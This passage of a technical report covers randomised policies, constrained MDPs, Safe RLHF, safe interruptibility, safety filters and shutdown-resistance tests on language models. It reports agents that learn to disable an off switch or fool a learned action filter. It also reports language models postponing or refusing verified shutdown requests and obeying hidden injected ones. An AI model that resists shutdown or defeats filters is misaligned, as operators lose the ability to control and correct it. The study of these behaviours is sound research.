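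A different design keeps the DReST reward and gives the network random numbers as an extra input, without specifying how to use them. The reward still depends on how often each trajectory length occurs. This design is close to a softmax policy, in which the network outputs probabilities and a random number generator picks the action. Thornley's argument depends on whether training rewards the agent for varying the trajectory length or for following a signal. Researchers could test whether this makes the predicted difference by training one model each way and giving both the prompts in which influencing shutdown has a downside.

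## Keeping average risk within a limit

In the shutdown experiments, the designers intended the agent to choose randomly. The best policy can also involve random choice when the designers didn't intend it. The standard example is an agent that should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected harm below a set level.

### When a limit makes the best policy random

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) attaches two numbers to each action, a reward and an amount of harm, which the literature usually calls a cost. The designers set a limit $d$, and the problem is

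$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's expected total reward and expected total harm.

In a simple example, an agent has one state and two actions. Action A earns a reward of 1 and causes a harm of 1, action B earns no reward and causes no harm, and the limit on expected harm is 0.3. If the agent takes A with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected harm both equal $p$, so the best policy within the limit takes A 30% of the time. A deterministic agent can respect the limit only by always taking B, which earns no reward.

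The theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal covers reward alone, so it doesn't apply when average harm is limited, but part of its proof still helps. Reward and harm both depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Without a limit on harm, one of the corners is always optimal. A limit cuts off part of the solid, and the best remaining point may lie on an edge between two corners, where the policy chooses some actions at random.

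Eitan Altman proved the general result in a 1999 book on constrained MDPs. According to the restatement in *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), some optimal policy ignores the past and needs no more random choices than there are limits. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) describes a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one limit, the agent has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state, even if there are thousands.

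The best policy also depends on how often the agent starts in each situation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a risky state and a safe one. In the risky state, the rewarding action uses up one unit of a safety allowance. Each start in the safe state adds a unit, and the allowance must not be negative on average. If three-quarters of episodes start in the risky state, the best policy takes the rewarding action there a third of the time. If only half do, it always takes that action there. An agent trained on the even mix would break the limit if risky starts were any more common in deployment.

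### Why a fixed penalty does not select the right mix

The obvious way to discourage harm is to subtract it from the reward with some weight $\mu$. In the example with A and B, a policy that takes A with probability $p$ then scores

$$p - \mu p = (1-\mu)\,p$$

With a penalty of 0.9, the best policy always takes A. With a penalty of 1.1, it always takes B. With a penalty of 1, every policy scores zero, so the 30% mix is no better than any other. A softmax policy can express that mix, but no fixed penalty makes it the single best policy. The mistaken belief that a well-chosen fixed penalty can replace a limit is known as the *scalarization fallacy*, because the penalty combines several goals into one number (a scalar).

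*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) notes an exception for limits that are extremely loose or tight. One of the two goals then dominates, and a deterministic policy comes close to the best one.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a fixed harm penalty $\mu$ can mix A and B. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives this policy as proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(R-\mu C)/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the harm and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reference policy splits evenly between A and B, the optimal policy takes A 30% of the time when $\mu = 1 + 0.85\beta$. However, as in the earlier 90–10 example, a weak KL penalty makes the split very sensitive to small errors in $\mu$. At $\beta = 0.001$, setting $\mu$ too low by 0.01 raises A's share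 from 30% to 99.99%.

Another option is to penalise only the amount by which the average exceeds the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \mu \max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\big)$$

In the example, any fixed $\mu$ above 1 makes taking A 30% of the time the only optimal policy. With $\mu = 2$, this policy scores 0.3, always taking B scores 0 and always taking A scores −0.4. This works because the penalty for taking A depends on how often the policy takes it, as in the rewards that steer a model towards chosen proportions. Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting $\mu$ to 100 keeps the average within 0.01 of the limit.

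### Adjusting the penalty during training

The standard method, primal-dual training, adjusts the penalty as the policy learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the penalty as a learned price for breaking the limit. After each policy update, the price changes according to

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,[\,J_C(\pi) - d\,]\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

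Suppose the policy in the example always switches to the best action at the current penalty per unit of harm, as a greedy agent would, and $\eta$ is 0.1. While the penalty is below 1, the agent always takes A, its harm exceeds the limit by 0.7, and each round adds 0.07 to the penalty. Once the penalty is above 1, the agent always takes B, and each round subtracts 0.03. In the long run, the agent takes A for three rounds out of every ten. Averaged over training, this is exactly the right rate, but no single policy takes A 30% of the time. Developers normally deploy the last policy, which here either causes harm every time or never earns any reward.

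A policy that changes gradually can still oscillate. The penalty on harm keeps rising until harm falls to the limit, but by then the penalty is too high and the policy overshoots. Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate this with the simplest game of this kind, in which one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. If both players move at once with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles about every 140 steps.

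Moskovitz and colleagues saw such swings when they trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The learning curve looked smooth when they averaged it over several runs.

Averaging network parameters from different points in training doesn't solve the problem, because the averaged network may not behave like a mixture of the originals. Developers could instead save many versions and pick one at random for each episode. That would reproduce the correct average, but some episodes would run with a version that ignores the limit.

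### Training methods whose last policy converges

Ding and colleagues proved that two modified methods bring the last policy itself close to the optimum. Their *regularised* method adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a term that keeps the weight on the risk penalty small. These give the problem a single solution and damp the swings, but they also shift the solution. With the regularisation strength of 0.08 that they used in an experiment, the policy in the example with A and B would settle at about 38% instead of 30%. Designers can correct for this by training with a stricter limit, about 0.215 in this example. The method may also be slow, since the number of steps needed to guarantee a given error grows at least 64-fold each time that error is halved.

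Their *optimistic* method uses a prediction of the next gradient. In its simplest form, which ReLOAD uses, it replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which assumes that the gradient will change by the same amount again. If harm exceeded the limit by 0.4 at the last step and by 0.3 now, the penalty weight on harm rises as though the excess were 0.2, so its rise slows before harm falls to the limit. Ding and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the problem, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

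In the experiment, ordinary primal-dual training kept oscillating, and its final policy exceeded the limit. PID control, an older remedy borrowed from control engineering, also accounts for how quickly the violation is changing. It stopped the oscillation but ended with much less reward. Both new methods met the limit, and the optimistic one earned the most reward.

ReLOAD applies optimistic updates to larger agents. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that making only the policy or only the penalty weight optimistic is not enough in general. When both were optimistic, the walker learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it below the height limit. In another test, the agent had to catch falling balls but could spend only a little time on the left side. The ordinary agent either stayed there too long or ignored balls that fell there, while ReLOAD's agent waited on the right until the last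 moment before crossing to catch them. On five simulated control tasks, ReLOAD scored higher than every alternative tested, including PID control and a fixed penalty weight set to the average from earlier runs.

The researchers chose these five tasks because ordinary agents oscillate on them. They found that an existing benchmark used extreme limits that avoid the oscillation, so good results on it are weak evidence that a method converges. Their proof covers a version of ReLOAD that optimises action counts directly, and they acknowledge that they have no theory for neural-network policies.

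### Giving the agent its running total

Changing an agent's inputs sometimes makes randomness unnecessary. Suppose an episode has ten choices between A, which adds 1 to total harm, and B, which adds nothing, and the limit on total harm is 3. An agent that takes A 30% of the time at random meets the limit on average, but exceeds it in 35% of episodes. A method called state augmentation gives the agent the running total of harm as an extra input, so it can take A until the total reaches 3 and then switch to B. This agent earns the same average reward and never exceeds the limit.

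This rule is deterministic, so even greedy Q-learning can learn it. A fixed penalty is also enough, provided it exceeds 1 and applies only to harm beyond the limit.

However, the limit now applies to every episode rather than to the average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), which gives the agent its remaining budget as an input, explains why randomising cannot improve on the best deterministic policy under such a limit. Mixing a safe action with an unsafe one can bring the average within the limit, but whenever the agent draws the unsafe action, it still goes on to break the limit in that episode. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves a similar result for agents that cannot see the full state, provided the limit must hold after every history the agent can reach.

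State augmentation requires measuring harm while the agent is running. It also works best when harm comes in small amounts. In the original single-choice example, a limit of 0.3 on every episode rules out A completely, because A always causes a harm of 1.

### Language models under a harm limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B using PPO with an adjustable penalty. After three rounds of training, human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful.

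Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the harm in every response, but reinforcement learning offered no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average harm instead. With many different prompts, a model can meet an average limit without randomising much, by answering some prompts harmfully and the rest harmlessly. The best policy for this objective gives harmful answers where they bring the largest gain in helpfulness, which may be on the requests that worry developers most.

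#### Do language models swing too?

The evidence so far is limited. Li, Ju and Shroff first tested a problem almost identical to the example with A and B, with the same rewards, a 30% limit and a weak KL penalty. Ordinary training diverged and optimistic training converged. But the KL penalty also damps swings, and a linear approximation near the optimum suggests that ordinary training would have converged too if both step sizes had been below about 0.24 instead of 0.6.

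They then trained Alpaca-7B with step sizes deliberately set large enough to make ordinary training unstable. Ordinary training produced a less safe model, while optimistic training met the limit and also earned more reward. By their description, they applied optimistic updates only to the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the safety constraint, and trained the policy with standard PPO. According to ReLOAD's theory, this is not enough in general, so the KL penalty may have provided the rest of the damping. The experiment shows that swings can harm a language model, but not how often they do so at ordinary settings.

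*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) combines DPO with an adjustable penalty. The penalty rose while the model's risk was above the limit and then fell, as intended. But the run lasted only 20 steps and started from a model already trained with a fixed penalty, so it could not show slow swings.

A policy that has converged can still break its limits on new prompts. In a mathematics experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained with GRPO and with PPO respected every limit on the training data, but their results shifted slightly on test data.

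#### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the main weakness of an average limit "safety compensation". If one response has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

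The RePO method counts the cost of a safe response as zero, so that it cannot offset an unsafe one. The average of these adjusted costs is zero only if every response is within the limit. Ordinary primal-dual theory assumes that some policy can get strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because the adjusted average can't be negative. RePO therefore raises its penalty up to a maximum and never lowers it.

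| Model | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Judged safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both Safe RLHF models had average risk scores far below the limit of zero, yet 9% and 23% of their responses exceeded it. RePO reduced these shares to 4% and 9%, and its models also scored higher for helpfulness. On Llama, RePO lowered the average risk score much further than Safe RLHF did, so part of its advantage there may come from stronger safety training overall. The averages for Alpaca are closer, so that comparison is more informative, although Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that its developers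 had already released.

GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe than the cost model did, so how well the limit works also depends on how accurate the harm score is. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. They trained a replacement on responses labelled directly as safe or unsafe. Human evaluators preferred the resulting language model to the alternatives in about 60% of comparisons, but its limit still applies to average risk.

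Other successors change the kind of limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires safety with high statistical confidence and another, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as it generates text.

### Rare but severe harm

A limit on average harm does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare disasters. A policy that causes 1 unit of harm in 30% of episodes averages 0.3 units per episode, and so does one that causes 1,000 units in 0.03% of episodes. A limit on tail risk can separate them because it applies to the average over only the worst episodes. For the worst 1%, that average is 1 unit for the first policy and 30 for the second.

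Different kinds of limit lead to very different policies in the example with A and B:

| What must not exceed 0.3 | How often the best policy takes A |
|---|---|
| Average harm over all choices | 30% |
| Average harm over the worst tenth of choices | 3% |
| Harm from every single choice | Never |

A tail limit can therefore still require a random policy, and it makes training harder. The algorithm must use each episode's total harm, and a critic that predicts only average harm is not enough. If the limit covers the worst 1% of episodes, only about ten in a batch of 1,000 help to estimate the harm in that tail.

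Keeping every episode within a limit requires unsafe actions to have a probability of exactly zero. A softmax policy gives every action a probability above zero, so a strict guarantee requires something outside the policy, such as a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

None of these limits helps with harm that never appears in training. A disaster that occurs in 0.03% of episodes is absent from about 74% of batches of 1,000 episodes, and the measured harm in those batches is zero under any of the definitions. Developers can search for such cases. From the second round of Safe RLHF, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that led to harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. This provides more examples of rare failures but makes them more common in training than in real use, so developers have to give those prompts less weight when estimating the average harm in deployment.

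## Indifference to being interrupted or overridden

Value-based methods are worse than policy-gradient methods at training agents to choose randomly, but they can be better at training agents to accept human control. When an operator sometimes overrides an agent's actions, ordinary Q-learning does not account for the overrides, while actor-critic training can teach the agent to prevent them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, the more important job. Half the time it rains when the robot is outside, and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The reward correctly described what the developers wanted, but the interventions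 changed what the robot learned. The robot would also have a reason to disable its stop button if it could.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses a button, the agent switches with probability $\theta$ to an interruption policy, such as standing still, and otherwise carries on as usual. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite being interrupted during learning, its own policy comes to perform as well as the best policy for a world without further interruptions. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

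### The next action in the update

Q-learning has this property, but SARSA does not. As in Cliff Walking, the two algorithms differ only in which next action they use to compute the update target. The table shows the target that each algorithm moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards.

| Algorithm | Target for $Q(s,a)$ | Next action assumed | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | The best one available | Yes |
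| SARSA | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$ | The one that really happens, even if the operator forces it | No |
| Safe SARSA | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',\tilde a)$, with $\tilde a$ drawn from $\pi$ | One drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator forces another | Yes |

If the operator forces a poor action in state $s'$, SARSA lowers the value of the action that led the agent there. Q-learning still uses the value of the best action in $s'$, so the forced action has no effect on earlier choices.

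Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action *b* earns a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. Action *a* earns 1 and takes the agent to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but the operator may force an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always taking *a* is worth 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, that policy is worth at most 1.75, while always taking *b* is worth 1.8. SARSA therefore learns to take *b* and stay in the first state, where the operator never interrupts. Q-learning estimates the value of *a* at 2 and *b* at 1.9, so it keeps taking *a*.

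Safe SARSA is their repair. It changes one term of the update, and it learns the same values as Q-learning once exploration fades.

These guarantees require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration gradually falls to zero. If an operator always interrupted in some state, the agent would never learn what its other actions there earn. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let interruptions fail occasionally. In one of their schedules, after $n$ visits to a state, the agent explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and an interruption fails with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The chance of trying any given action is then at least proportional to $1/n$. Because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ has no upper limit, the agent tries each action infinitely often.

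If $c' = 1$, the stop button fails one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. These are high failure rates for an emergency stop. Developers could instead let the agent explore in a simulator, where a failed stop does no harm.

Complex agents can have this property too. Orseau and Armstrong construct a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no real computer could run the agent. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy, such as REINFORCE, can have the property. They also note that an agent that knows about an interruption in advance should prepare for it, which may need a completely different solution.

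### Rainbow and A2C in small gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction on small neural networks by comparing A2C with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. In their off-switch test, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps. The route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A button disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a longer route.

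Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12. An agent that gets through directly earns 42, and one that is stopped by the interruption earns −100. With a 50% chance of interruption, going directly earns −29 on average, while pressing the button first earns 38. An algorithm that learns from the rewards it actually receives will favour the button. Q-learning's update assumes that the agent can take the best action in the corridor, so it in effect compares 42 with 38 and favours the direct route.

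A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, which matched the theory. But Rainbow's result depended on two details of the software. When an interruption replaced a move left with a move up, the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails in the corridor, and would have treated the interruption as an ordinary obstacle to avoid. The researchers also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards over several steps before using an estimate. With that feature on, the agent learns partly from what actually happens after an override.

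Another test with the same two algorithms produced the opposite ranking. An adversary predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other one. A2C learned to randomise and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory step took it towards one of the boxes. This strategy stopped working well as exploration decreased.

### Decision processes with modified actions

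Langlois and Everitt generalised the theory beyond interruptions. In an ordinary MDP, the agent performs the action its policy selects. In their *modified-action* MDP, a separate rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the probability that the agent performs action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The rule can describe an overseer's veto, a damaged motor or errors from compressing the policy to fit on a small chip. It can depend on the whole policy, as when an overseer inspects a network before allowing it to act.

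They then compared the objectives that different algorithms pursue. These objectives all have the same solutions in an ordinary MDP.

- *Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest total reward in the environment as it really is, modifications included. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and keep what works, pursue this objective.
- *Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning. Its equations contain the rewards, the transitions and a maximum over next actions, but not $P_A$. Their solution is therefore the best policy for an environment without modifications, even though the agent trains in one that has them.
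- *Virtual policy value* evaluates the agent's policy as if it always performed the actions it picks. Virtual SARSA, which uses the same target as Safe SARSA, pursues this objective and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the next action that the agent really performs, as ordinary SARSA does. It accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores any modification of the current action.

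An agent can respond to modifications in two ways. It can move to states where they matter less, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the modifications do not occur, for example by making a network look harmless to an inspector. Reward maximisation can favour both responses, while empirical SARSA can favour only the first. Q-learning and virtual SARSA favour neither.

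Empirical SARSA may also have no stable policy to converge to. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, an action is best unless the agent chooses it with certainty, in which case the environment substitutes a bad action. A greedy agent therefore has a reason to abandon any policy it adopts, as in the decision problem Death in Damascus.

Whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on its objective, and in particular on whether the next action in the update is one that the modification has already altered. Earlier work had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, and can learn about one policy while following another, or is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores modifications, like Q-learning.

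Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on the off-switch problem and on a simplified version of another gridworld, in which the agent passes a bottle of whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random, so the gold becomes hard to reach.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
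| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want with both the off switch and the whisky. Those that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore every modification of their future actions, whether by an operator or by drink. Virtual SARSA's result on the off switch was also less stable than it looks in the table, since individual runs moved back and forth between strategies. In another experiment, an overseer tested the agent in simulation before letting it act, and the algorithms again differed as the theory predicts.

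Designers can sometimes get both behaviours from Q-learning by choosing which action the software records. Q-learning ignores an operator's override if the software records the action the agent actually performs. When the agent is drunk, recording its intended action instead makes the stumbling part of the environment, so Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends solely on the current state and the policy's behaviour in that state.

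None of these theorems covers policy gradients. Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE on one small problem with three actions that earned 1, 0 and −1. The environment mostly performed the actions that the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the first two actions and earned −0.54. It neither ignored the modification nor exploited it, and the researchers left a precise explanation to future work.

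### Safety filters that replace actions

Ignoring modifications to the agent's actions is useful when interruptions are occasional and the agent should behave as if they won't happen again. It is a drawback when the modification is permanent, as with a safety filter that replaces each unsafe action the agent proposes with the nearest safe one. Developers want the agent to do as well as it can with the filter in place, so the learning algorithm has to take the filter into account.

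Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that Q-learning and policy gradients need different corrections. With Q-learning, the nearest safe action may not be the best safe action. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe action worth 10. The nearest safe action is worth 2, and another safe action, further away, is worth 8. The filter picks the one worth 2. Since the agent never performs unsafe actions, the value of 10 may also be no more than a guess. The remedy is to drop the replacement step and choose the highest-valued action among the safe ones, both when acting and in the update:

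$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ safe in } s'} Q(s',a')$$

For a stochastic policy trained with policy gradients, the correction is in the record-keeping. The update should use the probability of the action the policy proposed and the advantage of the action the filter let through:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(s, a_{\text{performed}})\;\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_{\text{proposed}} \mid s)\,\big]$$

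In the off-switch test, Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions only because the software recorded the action performed rather than the one the agent chose. The corrected policy gradient follows the reward that the agent earns under the filter. If developers treat an operator's interruptions the same way as the filter, it will also favour avoiding them.

For a deterministic policy, the gradient must exclude any direction in which the filter blocks change. If a filter caps a car's speed at 50 and the policy proposes 60, a small change in the proposal doesn't affect the car's speed, so the correct gradient for speed is zero. But the proposal can then stay at 60 even if the best speed is 40.

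*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines action aliasing, in which a safety filter replaces many different unsafe proposals with the same safe action. It compares treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy. Both approaches have the same optimal return, and for stochastic methods like A2C, which learn only the value of each state, the updates are also identical. With deterministic policies, a perfect critic gives all the aliased proposals the same value if the filter is part of the environment, while the gradient through the filter disappears if it is part of the policy. In experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, though suitable remedies could close or reverse the gap.

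A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action and the safe one. This moves the car's proposal from 60 down towards 50, where the policy can start to learn that 40 is better. But the penalty also rewards the agent for triggering the filter less often. That is harmless if the agent can do this only by proposing safer actions, but an agent that can influence the filter could earn the same reward by defeating it. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

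### Compensating the agent for interruptions

Another approach leaves the algorithm alone and changes the reward. As Orseau and Armstrong recount, Armstrong proposed in 2015 to pay an agent a compensatory reward for an interruption, and Soares and colleagues used the idea to make a large class of agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. This is known as utility indifference. The compensation equals what the agent would have earned by continuing minus what it will earn after the interruption:

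$$C = V_{\text{continue}} - V_{\text{interrupted}}$$

The warehouse robot would receive a reward of 1 whenever someone carried it in from the rain. A trip outside would then be worth 1 in any weather, so the robot would go out. Like DReST, this method changes the reward, so in principle it works with policy gradients as well as Q-learning. It can also handle a shutdown that ends the episode, if the agent receives the compensation before it stops.

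The method works only if the developers set the compensation correctly. If they give the robot 1.2, a rainy trip yields more reward than a dry one, so the robot has a reason to get itself shut down. If they give it 0.8, it has a reason to avoid shutdown. For a long task, nobody knows $V_{\text{continue}}$ exactly, so the developers have to estimate it. Q-learning is indifferent to overrides without such an estimate.

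Exact compensation also has two drawbacks. The robot has no reason to keep its stop button working, so it wouldn't give up even 0.01 of reward to repair a broken one. It also has no reason to make stopping safe. If an interruption makes the robot drop and break a box, $V_{\text{interrupted}}$ falls and the compensation rises by the same amount. An agent trained by Q-learning to ignore overrides has both drawbacks, because it also plans as if no one will interrupt it.

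### What the guarantee leaves out

Safe interruptibility covers actions that an operator overrides, but not reward that the agent loses because its run has ended. Suppose that in the off-switch example, with its 8-step and 12-step routes, the interruption ends the episode after four steps instead of holding the agent in place. The direct route then earns −4 half the time and 42 the other half, an average of 19, while pressing the button first still earns 38. Q-learning treats the end of the episode as an ordinary consequence of entering the corridor, so it learns to press the button. Whether Q-learning resists shutdown therefore depends on how the developers implement shutdown.

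The theorems for Q-learning and SARSA also assume a table with a separate value for every action in every state. A neural network shares its parameters across situations, so what it learns about obstacles in general may affect how it responds to an off switch it has never encountered. An agent that was never interrupted in training could still learn that finishing tasks matters, and then resist shutdown in deployment. A guarantee about how the learning update handles interruptions can't rule this out.

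The most important gap concerns language models, because developers train them mainly with policy gradients. If interruptions during training lower the return, a policy-gradient update discourages whatever led to them. Dropping interrupted runs from the data is not a reliable fix. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if operators mostly stop reckless runs that are going badly, the remaining reckless runs will mostly be ones that went well, making recklessness look better than it is.

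If training includes no interruptions, the update does not push the model towards accepting or resisting them. The model's response to shutdown then depends on what it has learned from other text and tasks.

### Shutdown resistance in language models

Recent experiments have measured how language models respond to shutdown, but they were not designed to compare training algorithms. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of agents doing software work and classified whether the model stopped, postponed, refused, or first checked a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 tests on seven models, the overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks and 1.4% on sessions with real developers.

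The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid an unauthorised shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read. The agent should ignore the hidden request and carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request (of 32) |
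|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The models also differ in size, data and training stages, so the differences between them are not evidence about algorithms. Comparing results within a single model is more informative. Fable 5 went from 0% to 23% when the researchers removed the signature check, although its training was the same. Much of what these tests measure is therefore how a model judges a particular request, including whether it trusts the sender. The results for hidden requests support this reading, since Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for 26 of the 32 unauthorised ones.

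Distrust doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, because 60.8% of non-compliant responses on the developer sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some of these may be mistakes about the format, because in 18.5% of non-compliant responses on those sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, the model put its task first. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a verified shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. When told that its token budget was nearly used up and that it should stop, it decided to apply a fix quickly before the budget ran out.

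If reinforcement learning had rewarded only finished tasks, we would expect a model to put the task first. But a model could also learn to do this from examples of diligent work, or it could give the original instruction more weight than the later one. The stated reasons can't show which explanation is right, and Biyani and colleagues do not treat them as proof of a model's underlying motivation.

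The definition of resistance also affects the results. *ShutdownMod* measures what an agent does after a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant. The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether models evaded a shutdown that would interrupt their task. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a broader definition for fine-tuned models, under which resistance includes pleading, bargaining, asking for a backup copy or stating a wish to avoid shutdown. A model could show this kind of resistance in conversation and still stop every time an operator told it to.

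To isolate the effect of the algorithm, researchers would have to train copies of one language model on the same interrupted tasks with different update rules, as Langlois and Everitt did with small agents. The researchers would also have to vary whether an interruption overrides an action or ends the run, because this alone can change what a Q-learning agent learns.

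## Learning from examples when to say "I don't know"

SFT did best in the three-action example because the developers wanted the model to copy the proportions in its examples. But copying good examples can teach the wrong behaviour when a model is learning to abstain. A model should say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but the people who write its examples rely on their own knowledge and can't see what the model knows.

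### Guessing and needless withholding

Here, a model "knows" an answer if it usually gives that answer when asked. Suppose the people who write the training examples answer 90 of 100 questions and write "I don't know" for the other 10. The model knows only 50 of the answers, all of which the writers also know. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model answers as often as the writers do, so training pushes it to answer 40 questions on which it can only guess.

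The model may have some internal sign that it lacks an answer, but these examples teach it to use that sign poorly. Of the 50 questions the model can't answer, the writers answered 40 and abstained on 10. If the model can tell that it lacks an answer, but not whether the writers had one, it minimises its loss by abstaining on 20% of these questions and guessing on the other 80%, so it still makes 40 guesses.

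If the numbers are reversed, the writers can answer 50 questions and the model can answer those and 40 more. Imitating the writers then teaches the model to say "I don't know" to 40 questions it could have answered.

| Out of 100 questions | Writers know 90, model knows 50 | Writers know 50, model knows 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives an answer it knows | 50 | 50 |
| Model guesses | 40 | 0 |
| Model abstains and lacks the answer | 10 | 10 |
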